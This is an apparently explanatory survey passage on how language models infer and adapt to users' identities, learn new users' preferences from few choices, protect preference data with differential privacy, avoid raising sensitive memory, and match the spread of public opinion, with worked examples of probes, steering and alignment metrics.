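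A cue about the user's identity also changes other parts of the prompt. Rewriting a question in another dialect alters its grammar and vocabulary, and adding a conversation introduces new topics. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to questions in the two dialects differed by 4% to 8%. A matched pair of prompts can therefore show that a cue affects the answer, but not that the model inferred anything about the user.

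### Reading the inference with a probe

To look for the inference itself, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. For an activation $h$, it gives each group $c$ the score

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

and predicts the group with the highest score. Training sets the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ from examples where the researcher knows the right answer.

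In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on introductions in which simulated users either stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no such information. They then applied the probes to 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, in which users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some of these topics were neutral and others were stereotypical of a group.

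After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified 98.8% of Gemma's users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Stating an identity helped, but Llama's probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases when a user's interests fitted stereotypes of another gender.

Asking the models directly rarely revealed this, since they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when users asked "What is my race?" or a similar question. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, for example, Llama wrote a story about the user's "culture" that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

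A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and it can be wrong. In neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma tended to classify users as children, although nothing in the text suggested they were.

### Changing the inferred attribute

A stronger test is to change the representation and see whether the answer changes too. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for a chosen group to the activation:

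$$h' = h + N w_c$$

Suppose the weights are (1, 0) for "man" and (0, 1) for "woman", with no constants. An activation of (1, 2) scores 1 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Adding three times the weights for "man" gives (4, 2), so "man" scores higher. This steering worked well when the user had stated an identity, and the stated group then appeared more often in the models' answers. It mostly failed when the user had not stated one. Steering towards "no information" made the stereotyped group appear even more often in answers to indirect questions.

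In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) removed the effect of a cue instead. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations with the same structure, one with cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games and the other with neutral details. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50 pairs for each of nine groups. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users did not change any model's recommendations.

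They then compared the activations in each pair, at the layers that had most influence on the answer. In the best case, the size of the difference had a correlation of 0.87 with the size of the change in recommendations, though for several age groups the correlation was close to zero. Averaging the differences across pairs gives a direction $v$, scaled to length one, which they subtracted from the activation:

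$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

If $v$ is (1, 0) and $h$ is (3, 4), then $\alpha = 1$ gives (0, 4), which removes the component of $h$ along $v$. The largest effects came at $\alpha = 5$, which gives (−12, 4) and so reverses that component and makes it much larger. At this strength, when the conversation also contained age cues, the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the cued race fell by 13 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.8 points.

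Removing one attribute sometimes affected another. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction reduced gender-stereotyped films by 17 points and left race-related ones almost unchanged, but in Qwen3-8B, race-related and age-related films fell together.

These experiments show that the activations influence the answers, but they don't show that the activations represent the user's identity. A model that recommends a film about Black history after a mention of Kwanzaa may be responding to the topic rather than to a guess about who the user is. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

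### Real conversations and the effect of topic

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put real conversations from PRISM before questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, then compared the answers given to different groups. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B responded differently to Black and white users on more than half of the questions in some subjects. But for yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers, and a statistically significant difference in probability can be too small to change the answer.

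In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the answers themselves, using three other models and a second set of conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the largest gap in recommended salary averaged $342. For yes-or-no questions, the average gap was between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. Individual conversations had much larger effects, changing recommended salaries by up to $20,000 and the share of "yes" answers by up to 50 percentage points.

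The models were also poor at inferring who the users were. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. The topic of the conversation best predicted the advice. People who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had discussed budgets or job hunting got lower ones.

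This can still disadvantage one group, since groups tend to discuss different topics. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why the model recommends slightly lower salaries to them. Removing all information about age from the activations could leave this gap in place.

### Dialect and names

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), they found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group, but judged people negatively when their text was in African American English. The gap was widest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Reward models may contribute to this gap, since they often score text in this dialect lower and are on average 4% less accurate on it.

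Newer models still make such judgments. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated text in African American English as less professional and its writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 of them. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found dialect bias in judgments about housing and extended the test to Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. Such judgments about writers matter when a company uses a model to screen applicants, but these studies don't establish that users who write in these dialects get worse help.

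Names now seem to have little effect on advice. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to the user's identity across seven models and 24 combinations of task and attribute. Putting a name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) produced significant differences between groups in one of the 24 combinations, while stating the user's age, gender or race in the user's own message did so in 20.

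### Inferred political orientation

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One set of views was typical of Republican voters in the US and the other of Democratic voters, but neither named a party. The researchers entered the views either as custom instructions or through conversations that ChatGPT saved to memory, then asked eight questions on other subjects.

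ChatGPT framed many answers to match the user's implied party. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT with the Republican custom instructions suggested church programmes and secure borders. With the Democratic ones, it suggested climate action and education for girls and marginalised groups. Memory produced similar shifts. Answers emphasised local action and the economy more for the Republican user, and democracy and global problems more for the Democratic one. Answers about climate change and recent scientific developments differed little.

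The researchers also measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap between the two Republican versions averaged 0.23, no higher than the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic versions using memory. Most questions were asked only once in each setup, so chance could explain some of the differences. The border and church suggestions are hard to dismiss as chance, but the study is too small to show how often such shifts happen.

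### Models that hear the user

A voice gives clues to age and gender even when the words don't. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept speech. To measure stereotyping, they had the models choose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype of the speaker and one that contradicted it. A balanced model would choose each 50% of the time. To measure personalization, they asked the models to adapt to the speaker.

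Some models seemed fair only because they didn't use what they could detect in a speaker's voice. Qwen3-Omni recognised 88% of elderly speakers as elderly but chose the stereotypical continuation for them 53% of the time. When the prompt also stated the speaker's age, that share rose to 85%. Across the eight models, stating the age raised the share of stereotypical choices for elderly speakers by an average of 20 percentage points.

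The models also adapted poorly when asked to. With spoken questions, they shifted towards a style suited to children whether the speaker was a child or an adult. On health questions where the right answer depended on sex, they picked the correct version for 83% of female voices but only 32% of male ones, though they could usually identify a speaker's gender. Stating the gender in text largely fixed this. The voices were synthetic, so results with real speakers may differ.

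### When adapting is justified

Ambilduke and colleagues count demographic personalization as appropriate only when the user requests it. This rule is easy to test, but it seems too strict for children, who rarely ask for age-appropriate answers. Yan and colleagues warn that stopping a model from responding to signs that a user is a child could remove useful protection along with the stereotypes.

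It seems more useful to ask whether the attribute affects what a good answer is, and how strong the evidence is that the user has it. Someone who asks what a variable is in programming probably needs a beginner's explanation, whatever their age or background. Their dialect isn't evidence that they need one. Sex can matter in medicine. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea are heart attack symptoms in many women. But a user's sex shouldn't affect the salary a model recommends for the same job and experience.

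Adapting the explanation also shouldn't make it less accurate. A 2024 study by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models gave fewer factually correct answers to users whose biographies suggested less education or weaker English. A group's average can also be a poor guide to one person. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested did worst on users whose preferences went against stereotypes.

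### Asking, showing and suppressing

The simplest remedy is to ask the user, but asking about identity can backfire because models respond much more strongly to a stated identity than to an implied one. In Weeber and colleagues' tests, older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. An assistant should therefore ask about what the answer depends on, such as the user's experience or symptoms.

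Another option is to show users what the model has inferred. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues designed a dashboard that uses probes to display a model's assumptions about the user and steering to let the user change them. Such a display could expose a wrong guess that the model wouldn't mention when asked. But its accuracy depends on its probes, and in the 2026 study of real conversations, the best probes scored about 70 out of 100 at telling two equally common groups apart, where guessing scores about 50. A list of inferred attributes would also miss the effect of having discussed luxury travel. Little is known about how such inferences affect people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalized models, calls this an important gap, since its own models had instructions not to speculate about users.

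Suppressing the inference is hard. In the 2026 study of real conversations, telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics reduced differences only on political questions, and in Yan and colleagues' tests it sometimes increased stereotyping. Editing the activations worked better, but it requires access to the model's internals and can also remove useful adaptation. A user can remove the influence of cues and topics from earlier conversations by asking in a new chat with memory switched off, but the dialect or voice in which they ask the question can still affect the response.

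## Adapting to a new user with little data, and keeping that data private

An assistant that avoids guessing who a new user is has to learn their tastes from what they say and choose. It has almost no data at first, which is known as the cold start problem. *One Adapts to Any*, for example, set aside half of each person's PRISM conversations for testing, which left only about three per person to learn from. The problem also recurs when an established user raises a new topic, as when someone who has discussed only code with an assistant first asks about back pain.

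When a system has no data about a new user, the natural fallback is to treat them as the average of existing users, as P-DPO does with its generic user. Asking the user questions takes up their time, so the answers have to improve on that average enough to justify asking.

### What one answer tells the system

Suppose that a newcomer is equally likely to have the user weights of either person in the LoRe example, (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8). Offered the same two answers, the first person picks A 73% of the time and the second 12% of the time. If the newcomer picks A, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they have the first set of weights:

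$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.86$$

The expected weight on the first reward rises from 0.50 to 0.72, whereas LoRe's fit to a single choice sets that weight to 1.

The same calculation shows which question to ask. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 for a 50–50 belief between two possibilities and 0 for certainty. The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer. Starting from the 50–50 belief, three possible questions compare as follows:

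| Scores of the two answers | First answer chosen, weights (0.8, 0.2) | First answer chosen, weights (0.2, 0.8) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 3) | 73% | 12% | 0.30 bits |
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 92% | 8% | 0.59 bits |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The system should ask the middle question. If it asked whichever question had the least predictable answer, it might choose the last one, which reveals nothing about the user because everyone is equally likely to give either answer.

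### PReF: choosing between answers

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a system that learns shared rewards and then chooses which questions to ask a new user. Like LoRe, it approximates a table of people's preferences as the product of two smaller tables. Singular value decomposition provides starting values for the user weights and the shared rewards, and training refines both with the usual log-loss and a penalty on large weights. Results varied much more between training runs when the researchers left out either these starting values or the penalty.

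For a new user, PReF looks for the pair of answers about which its prediction could be most wrong. If $d$ lists the differences between two answers' scores on the shared rewards, it looks for the pair with the largest value of

$$d^{\top} H^{-1} d, \qquad H = \beta I + \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the questions asked so far, $p_s$ is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer in question $s$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the user has answered four questions, each with a $p_s$ of ½ and answers that differ by 1 point on the first reward only. Another such question has a value of ½, while one whose answers differ by 1 point on the second reward only has a value of 1, so PReF asks about the second reward. It has a language model write two answers that differ in this way, so it doesn't need ready-made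 pairs.

In simulations, 15 questions chosen like this worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Language models played the users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise answers. After 20 choices, PReF's answers beat unpersonalized ones 85% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL and 61% for PAL. After five choices, PReF and VPL did equally well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from the first 15 comparisons, and in the other 15 its personalized answers beat GPT-4o's 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The shared rewards came entirely from simulated users, so this result means they carried over to real people to some extent. But the volunteers compared personalized answers only with GPT-4o's originals, not with answers adapted to somebody else, so it is hard to know how much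 of the gain came from changes nearly everyone would like.

### CAPE: asking about preferences directly

A system can ask users what they want instead of showing them pairs of answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of leading models in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a response that matched those preferences less well than a generic answer.

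The CAPE system first learns which preferences go together from complete profiles of earlier users. It then asks a new user about one criterion at a time, updates its estimate of their preferences by Bayes' rule, and predicts their whole profile, including criteria it never asked about. In one example, where the task is to explain why someone might walk to work, CAPE next asks about formal definitions if the user rejects a conversational tone, or about humour if they want one. GPT-4.1 then writes an answer to fit the predicted profile.

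The researchers tested CAPE on simulated users in four subjects. Each user cared about two to four criteria, and every method that asked questions could ask five. They measured how much of the possible benefit each method achieved:

$$\frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{full profile}} - S_{\text{generic}}} \times 100$$

where $S$ is GPT-4.1's rating of how well an answer matches the user's preferences. A generic answer therefore gets 0, and an answer written with the user's full profile gets 100.

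| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The reinforcement learning baseline was an 8-billion-parameter model trained to ask questions that lead to well-matched answers. CAPE's belief model has about 12,000 parameters, yet it reached the same scores with 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions. When two users answered differently, CAPE asked them different follow-up questions 39% to 62% of the time. The baseline did so at most 28% of the time, and in mathematics it asked everyone the same questions.

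This comparison overstates the value of asking questions. Treating every user as average, without asking anything, scored 75.5, well above reinforcement learning, so CAPE's five questions added only 5.3 points. Most of that gain came from the learned links between preferences, without which further questions hardly helped. With the links, five random questions closed 21% of the gap between assuming an average user and knowing the full profile, and five well-chosen ones closed 24%. Real people may also give vaguer and less consistent answers than simulated ones.

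### Training a good starting point

Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, prepares for new users by practising on existing ones. Like LoRe, it gives each person a weighted sum of shared rewards. In training, it pretends that person $h$ has just arrived, and adjusts a common set of starting weights $w_0$ by one step on a tenth of that person's choices:

$$w_h = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_h(w_0)$$

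Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla L_h$ is the gradient of the log-loss on those choices. Training then adjusts $w_0$ and the shared rewards so that $w_h$ better predicts the person's other choices. The starting weights don't have to suit anyone well, provided that one gradient step makes them suit a given person.

The method also gives more influence to people whose choices it still predicts badly after this step. It multiplies each person's loss $L$ by $\sigma((L-\tau)/\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the median loss of the people in the current batch and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The multiplier is 0.73 for someone whose loss is 0.5 above the median and 0.27 for someone whose loss is 0.5 below it.

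The gains on real people's choices were small. For PRISM participants absent from training, the method was 64.9% accurate, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model and 63.1% for LoRe. Basing it on a newer reward model raised its accuracy to 65.2%. The extra weight on hard-to-learn people raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is still worse than guessing. Some of that shortfall must be chance, because each person had only a few test choices and some people fell into the worst tenth through bad luck.

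FSPO combines the same kind of training with DPO, so it adapts the policy directly instead of a reward model. It trains on synthetic users, who can supply as many choices as a developer wants. PReF's test with volunteers is some evidence that what is learned from synthetic users can transfer to real ones. The risk is that the language model simulating these users gives them tidier, more stereotyped tastes than real people have, and the policy learns to adapt to those tastes.

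### Priors from a language model

A new service has no earlier users to learn from. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) suggests asking a language model what a new user is likely to want. In one test, Swiss travellers choose between trains, cars and a proposed high-speed line, and the model estimates how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30, saving 20 minutes is worth as much as saving 10 francs. The system uses such estimates to set the centre of a bell curve over the weights the person gives to factors such as time and price, then updates the curve with the person's actual choices.

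The researchers used seven datasets of real people's choices, six from surveys about hypothetical options and one from actual trips in London. Before the system had seen any choices by a person, this prior predicted that person's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior with no information. It was about as useful as surveying 6 to 40 people when judged by log-loss, but only as useful as surveying about six people at most when judged by accuracy, except on a dataset about beer.

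Most of its value came from the language model's general knowledge of the task. Adding details such as age and income lowered accuracy on four of the seven datasets. The model was also overconfident, and the ranges around its estimates had to be widened about 16-fold before the system could learn from choices at a reasonable speed. None of these datasets involved chatbot answers. A liking for warmth or brevity also has no natural unit like francs per hour. Arcanjo and colleagues had the model rate credit card features from −100 to 100 because the public data disguised the real amounts, and a similar scale might work for chatbot answers.

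### What a few preferences can reveal

CAPE can predict answers that a user never gave, so anyone who obtained the user's data and the model could predict them too. Combined with the shared rewards, a user's weights show which answers about politics, religion or medicine that person would probably prefer, even though the weights look meaningless on their own.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that even one choice between answers to a politically charged question can expose a person's beliefs. The request itself may reveal more. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Few people fit that description, so the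 message could identify the engineer even without a name. An assistant's memory can collect many such details in plain language.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the outcome of training. Suppose that two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, differ in a single record. A randomized training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible outcomes,

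$$P[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the outcome would be almost as likely if the record were different, so the outcome reveals little about the record. The constant $\delta$, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, an observer who is 50% sure that someone preferred answer A can become at most 73% sure by studying the trained model. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the limit is 62%, and with $\varepsilon = 16$ it is so close to 100% that the guarantee means little.

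The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Jiang and colleagues protect only the label marking which answer won, and assume the prompt and both answers are public. Cho and Sun protect the whole entry, including the prompt, which matters for the engineer with Parkinson's disease. Neither guarantee covers everything one person contributed.

A simple way to protect a label is to reverse it at random. To achieve $\varepsilon = 1$, the system keeps each label with 73% probability and reverses it otherwise. Suppose a person chooses the short answer 20 times out of 20. An observer who sees the noisy labels can't be sure about any one choice, but about 15 of the 20 will still favour short answers, which makes the person's taste obvious. Protecting the 20 choices together at $\varepsilon = 1$ would require $\varepsilon = 0.05$ for each, so the system would keep each label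 only 51% of the time.

### Why noise conflicts with personalization

User-level differential privacy conflicts with personalization because it requires the outcome to be nearly the same no matter whose data the system uses. Suppose two people want opposite answers, and a system has to choose the right one for each while protecting all their data at $\varepsilon = 1$. No method can be right more than 73% of the time on average, because a more accurate choice would reveal too much about whose data it was.

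Noise also makes estimates less accurate when there is less data to average it out. If the system keeps 73% of labels, reverses the rest, and corrects for the reversals, its estimate of how often someone prefers short answers will typically be off by about 40 percentage points after six choices. With 161,000 choices from a population, the size of HH-RLHF, the error would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

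One way to avoid the conflict is to limit who can see the personal part of the model. A developer could add noise when training the shared rewards and keep each person's weights on that person's device, where the weights need no noise. CAPE's small belief model could also run on the device, although the language model that writes the answer still needs the predicted profile.

### The measured cost of privacy

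Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, adds noise where it does least harm. In DPO, reversing a label changes the update to the policy along only one direction, which the prompt and the two answers determine. The update's size along that direction is proportional to a number $\psi$ between 0 and 1, and reversing the label changes $\psi$ to $\psi - 1$. PrivDPO replaces $\psi$ with

$$\psi + \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} \;\text{ with probability } \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}, \qquad \psi - 1 - \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

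If $\psi$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the result is 1.08 with a probability of 73% and −1.08, which pushes the policy the wrong way, with a probability of 27%. The average is still exactly 0.5, whereas reversing labels before training biases the average.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked the answer that people preferred above the other one:

| Method | What it protects | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy |
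|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | – | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO | Each label | 1 | 63.6% |
| PrivDPO | Each label | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Reversing labels at random | Each label | 1 | 60.3% |
| Reversing labels at random | Each label | 0.5 | 58.6% |
| Adding noise to every parameter's update | Each whole entry | 16 | 55% |

Protecting labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ therefore worsens results only slightly when the aim is to learn what a large population prefers. Protecting whole entries worsened results much more, even with a very weak guarantee, and training took six times as long. Cho and Sun reduce this loss by adding noise only when training the reward model. The original policy then generates several answers and the private reward model ranks them, so noise never enters the policy's parameters. They report better results than earlier private methods at every privacy level they tested.

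None of these methods learns an individual's taste. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to do so with federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends a server only changes to the model. The paper adapts VPL, which infers a latent variable for each person. With so little data on each device, VPL tends not to use this variable, so each device also learns from the latent variables of others.

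The experiment used HH-RLHF, divided among 100 simulated devices. Half the devices had only helpfulness labels, and the other half had only harmlessness labels. With Gemma 2B, the trained model beat the original on helpfulness 60% of the time, compared with 53% for plain federated VPL and 41% for federated DPO. On harmlessness, the figures were 92%, 80% and 75%. Each round of training took 1.18 times as long as federated DPO, and each device sent an extra 256 bytes.

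Those 256 bytes are the weak point for privacy. They hold the mean and variance of the device's latent variable, which summarizes its owner's preferences, and the algorithm adds no noise to them. The original conversations stay on the device, but the server uses the means to group devices with similar preferences and passes the summaries on to other devices.

### When to leave sensitive history unmentioned

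Even when data is kept from outsiders, an assistant must still decide how to use it with the person it came from. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants bring up sensitive history without a reason. In one case, a user asks for ideas for a low-key Saturday to help them feel like themselves again. Their earlier conversations mention painting and cycling, but also a gender transition and an LGBTQ support group. An assistant that suggests some sketching and a bike ride makes good use of memory, while one that suggests reconnecting with the support group reopens a private subject the user hadn't raised in this request.

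The benchmark has 2,400 harmless requests, each paired with a history that contains one marked sensitive disclosure. Its rule is that sensitive history should shape an answer only if the current message gives a reason to use it. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for unrequested use of earlier information:

| Model | No memory | Full history | Three retrieval systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 11.2 | 8.9–26.6 |
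| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 70.9 | 51.3–72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 83.0 | 57.4–79.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 82.2 | 69.7–81.4 |

A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also found more unrequested use with memory in every comparison. The retrieval systems passed on the marked disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases, but three of the models scored above 50. This was partly because other notes and summaries contained related sensitive details.

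As with sycophancy, a relevance filter is unlikely to solve this, because the support group is relevant to feeling like oneself. Xu and colleagues had more success adding one sentence to the prompt that asked for restraint. They also found that when the user explicitly invited the assistant to draw on earlier conversations, use of the sensitive disclosure rose by 27 to 41 points on a 100-point scale, but the answers were no more helpful and more often went further into the user's history than the request called for.

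## Matching the range of opinion in a population

Personalization tries to predict what one user wants, whereas distributional pluralism aims to match the proportions in which a whole population answers. Researchers call a close match distributional alignment. Wu and Bodhwani write the aim as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ and $P_H$ are the model's and the people's distributions over answers $y$, $x$ is the question and $g$ is the population.

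### Probabilities, samples and estimates

Researchers measure a model's distribution in three ways, which are easy to confuse. They can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters, collect many answers and count them, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

The probabilities and the counts agree if the model replies with one letter, drawn at random according to its probabilities. But many applications always take the most likely token, so an option with a probability of 51% is chosen every time. Answers written in full sentences also may not follow the letter probabilities. The percentages are an estimate of what other people think, so they need not match how the model itself answers.

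In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how often a biased coin came up heads and asked for a flip. The probabilities the models gave to heads and tails were far from those in the prompt. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the chance of heads.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found a similar gap on the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. When three models predicted a group's opinion, on 37% of questions the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest probability. A model's good estimate of a group's opinion is therefore weak evidence about what the model will answer.

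### Measuring the distance

Suppose a question has four ordered options, from "very likely" to "very unlikely":

| | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Gap between running totals | 50 points | 30 points | 10 points | 0 points |

Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

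$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P_M(y) - P_H(y)| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5$$

Half of the model's answers would have to change to match the people's. This measure ignores the order of the options, so moving an answer from "very likely" to "somewhat likely" counts as much as moving it to "very unlikely".

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options, it is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, here 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 steps. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the result is 0.3 of the maximum.

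A low distance can mislead when opinion is nearly evenly spread. Of the 66 countries and regions that Liu and colleagues compared, Mongolia came second in agreement with the percentages stated by OLMo 3.1 32B, a model that has seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is close to evenly split, and the model tends to give nearly even percentages for every question, so the two match without any knowledge of Mongolia.

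### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of US adults. A model's score is one minus the scaled Wasserstein distance, averaged over questions, so the model in the table above would get 0.7. Every demographic group in the study was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys.

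More recently, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reported OpinionQA scores for GPT-4.1 of 0.688 for the whole public, 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. These scores come from the probabilities of the option letters, which give the worst results. Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as a named group, such as Democrats, on both datasets and on a new set of opinions about books. The average total variation was:

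| Model | Option probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

The option probabilities of all three models scored worse than a uniform distribution over the options, which would have scored 0.363.

### Why preference training narrows the answers

As with short and long answers, the best policy under a KL penalty favours the more popular option out of proportion to its support. Suppose the starting model matches the population perfectly, with answers at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Suppose also that people comparing two answers choose each in proportion to its support, so the 40% answer beats the 10% answer four times out of five. A Bradley-Terry reward is then the logarithm of an answer's support $p$, plus a constant, and the best policy is

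$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; p(y) \cdot e^{\log p(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the shares become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the most popular answer gets 96% and the second gets nearly all the rest. The reward model scores each answer separately, so the policy gets no reward for variety and gets less reward whenever it gives a less popular answer.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by comparing three base models, trained only to continue text, with their post-trained versions. The models answered 59 Pew questions about the economy in their own words, as members of various groups, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The total variation distance from real opinion was 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained models. The post-trained models also exaggerated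 the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

When asked for percentages instead, the post-trained models generally did better than the base models. Post-training seems to preserve knowledge of public opinion, or even make it easier to elicit, while making the answers less varied. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because post-training has several stages and nobody has established which of them reduces the variety.

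### Training on survey results

The direct remedy is to train on the survey percentages themselves. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, built SubPOP, a dataset with the answers of 22 US groups to 3,229 Pew questions. They fine-tuned base models to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_H \,\|\, P_M) = \sum_y P_H(y \mid x, g)\,\log\frac{P_H(y \mid x, g)}{P_M(y \mid x, g)}$$

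The loss is largest when the model assigns little probability to an answer that many people give. It would be infinite for the model in the worked example, because that model never gives two answers that 30% of people chose.

Training reduced Llama 3 70B's scaled Wasserstein distance from 0.138 to 0.094 on OpinionQA questions about topics absent from the training data, and from 0.160 to 0.096 on questions from another organisation's survey. A fresh sample of real respondents would itself be about 0.03 away, so the target is not zero. The training also improved results for groups it had left out. For age groups, which were among them, a smaller model closed about 45% of the gap between its original distance and that of a fresh human sample, almost the same as for the groups it had trained on. However, Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing another model's distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would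 take 25 times as much data.

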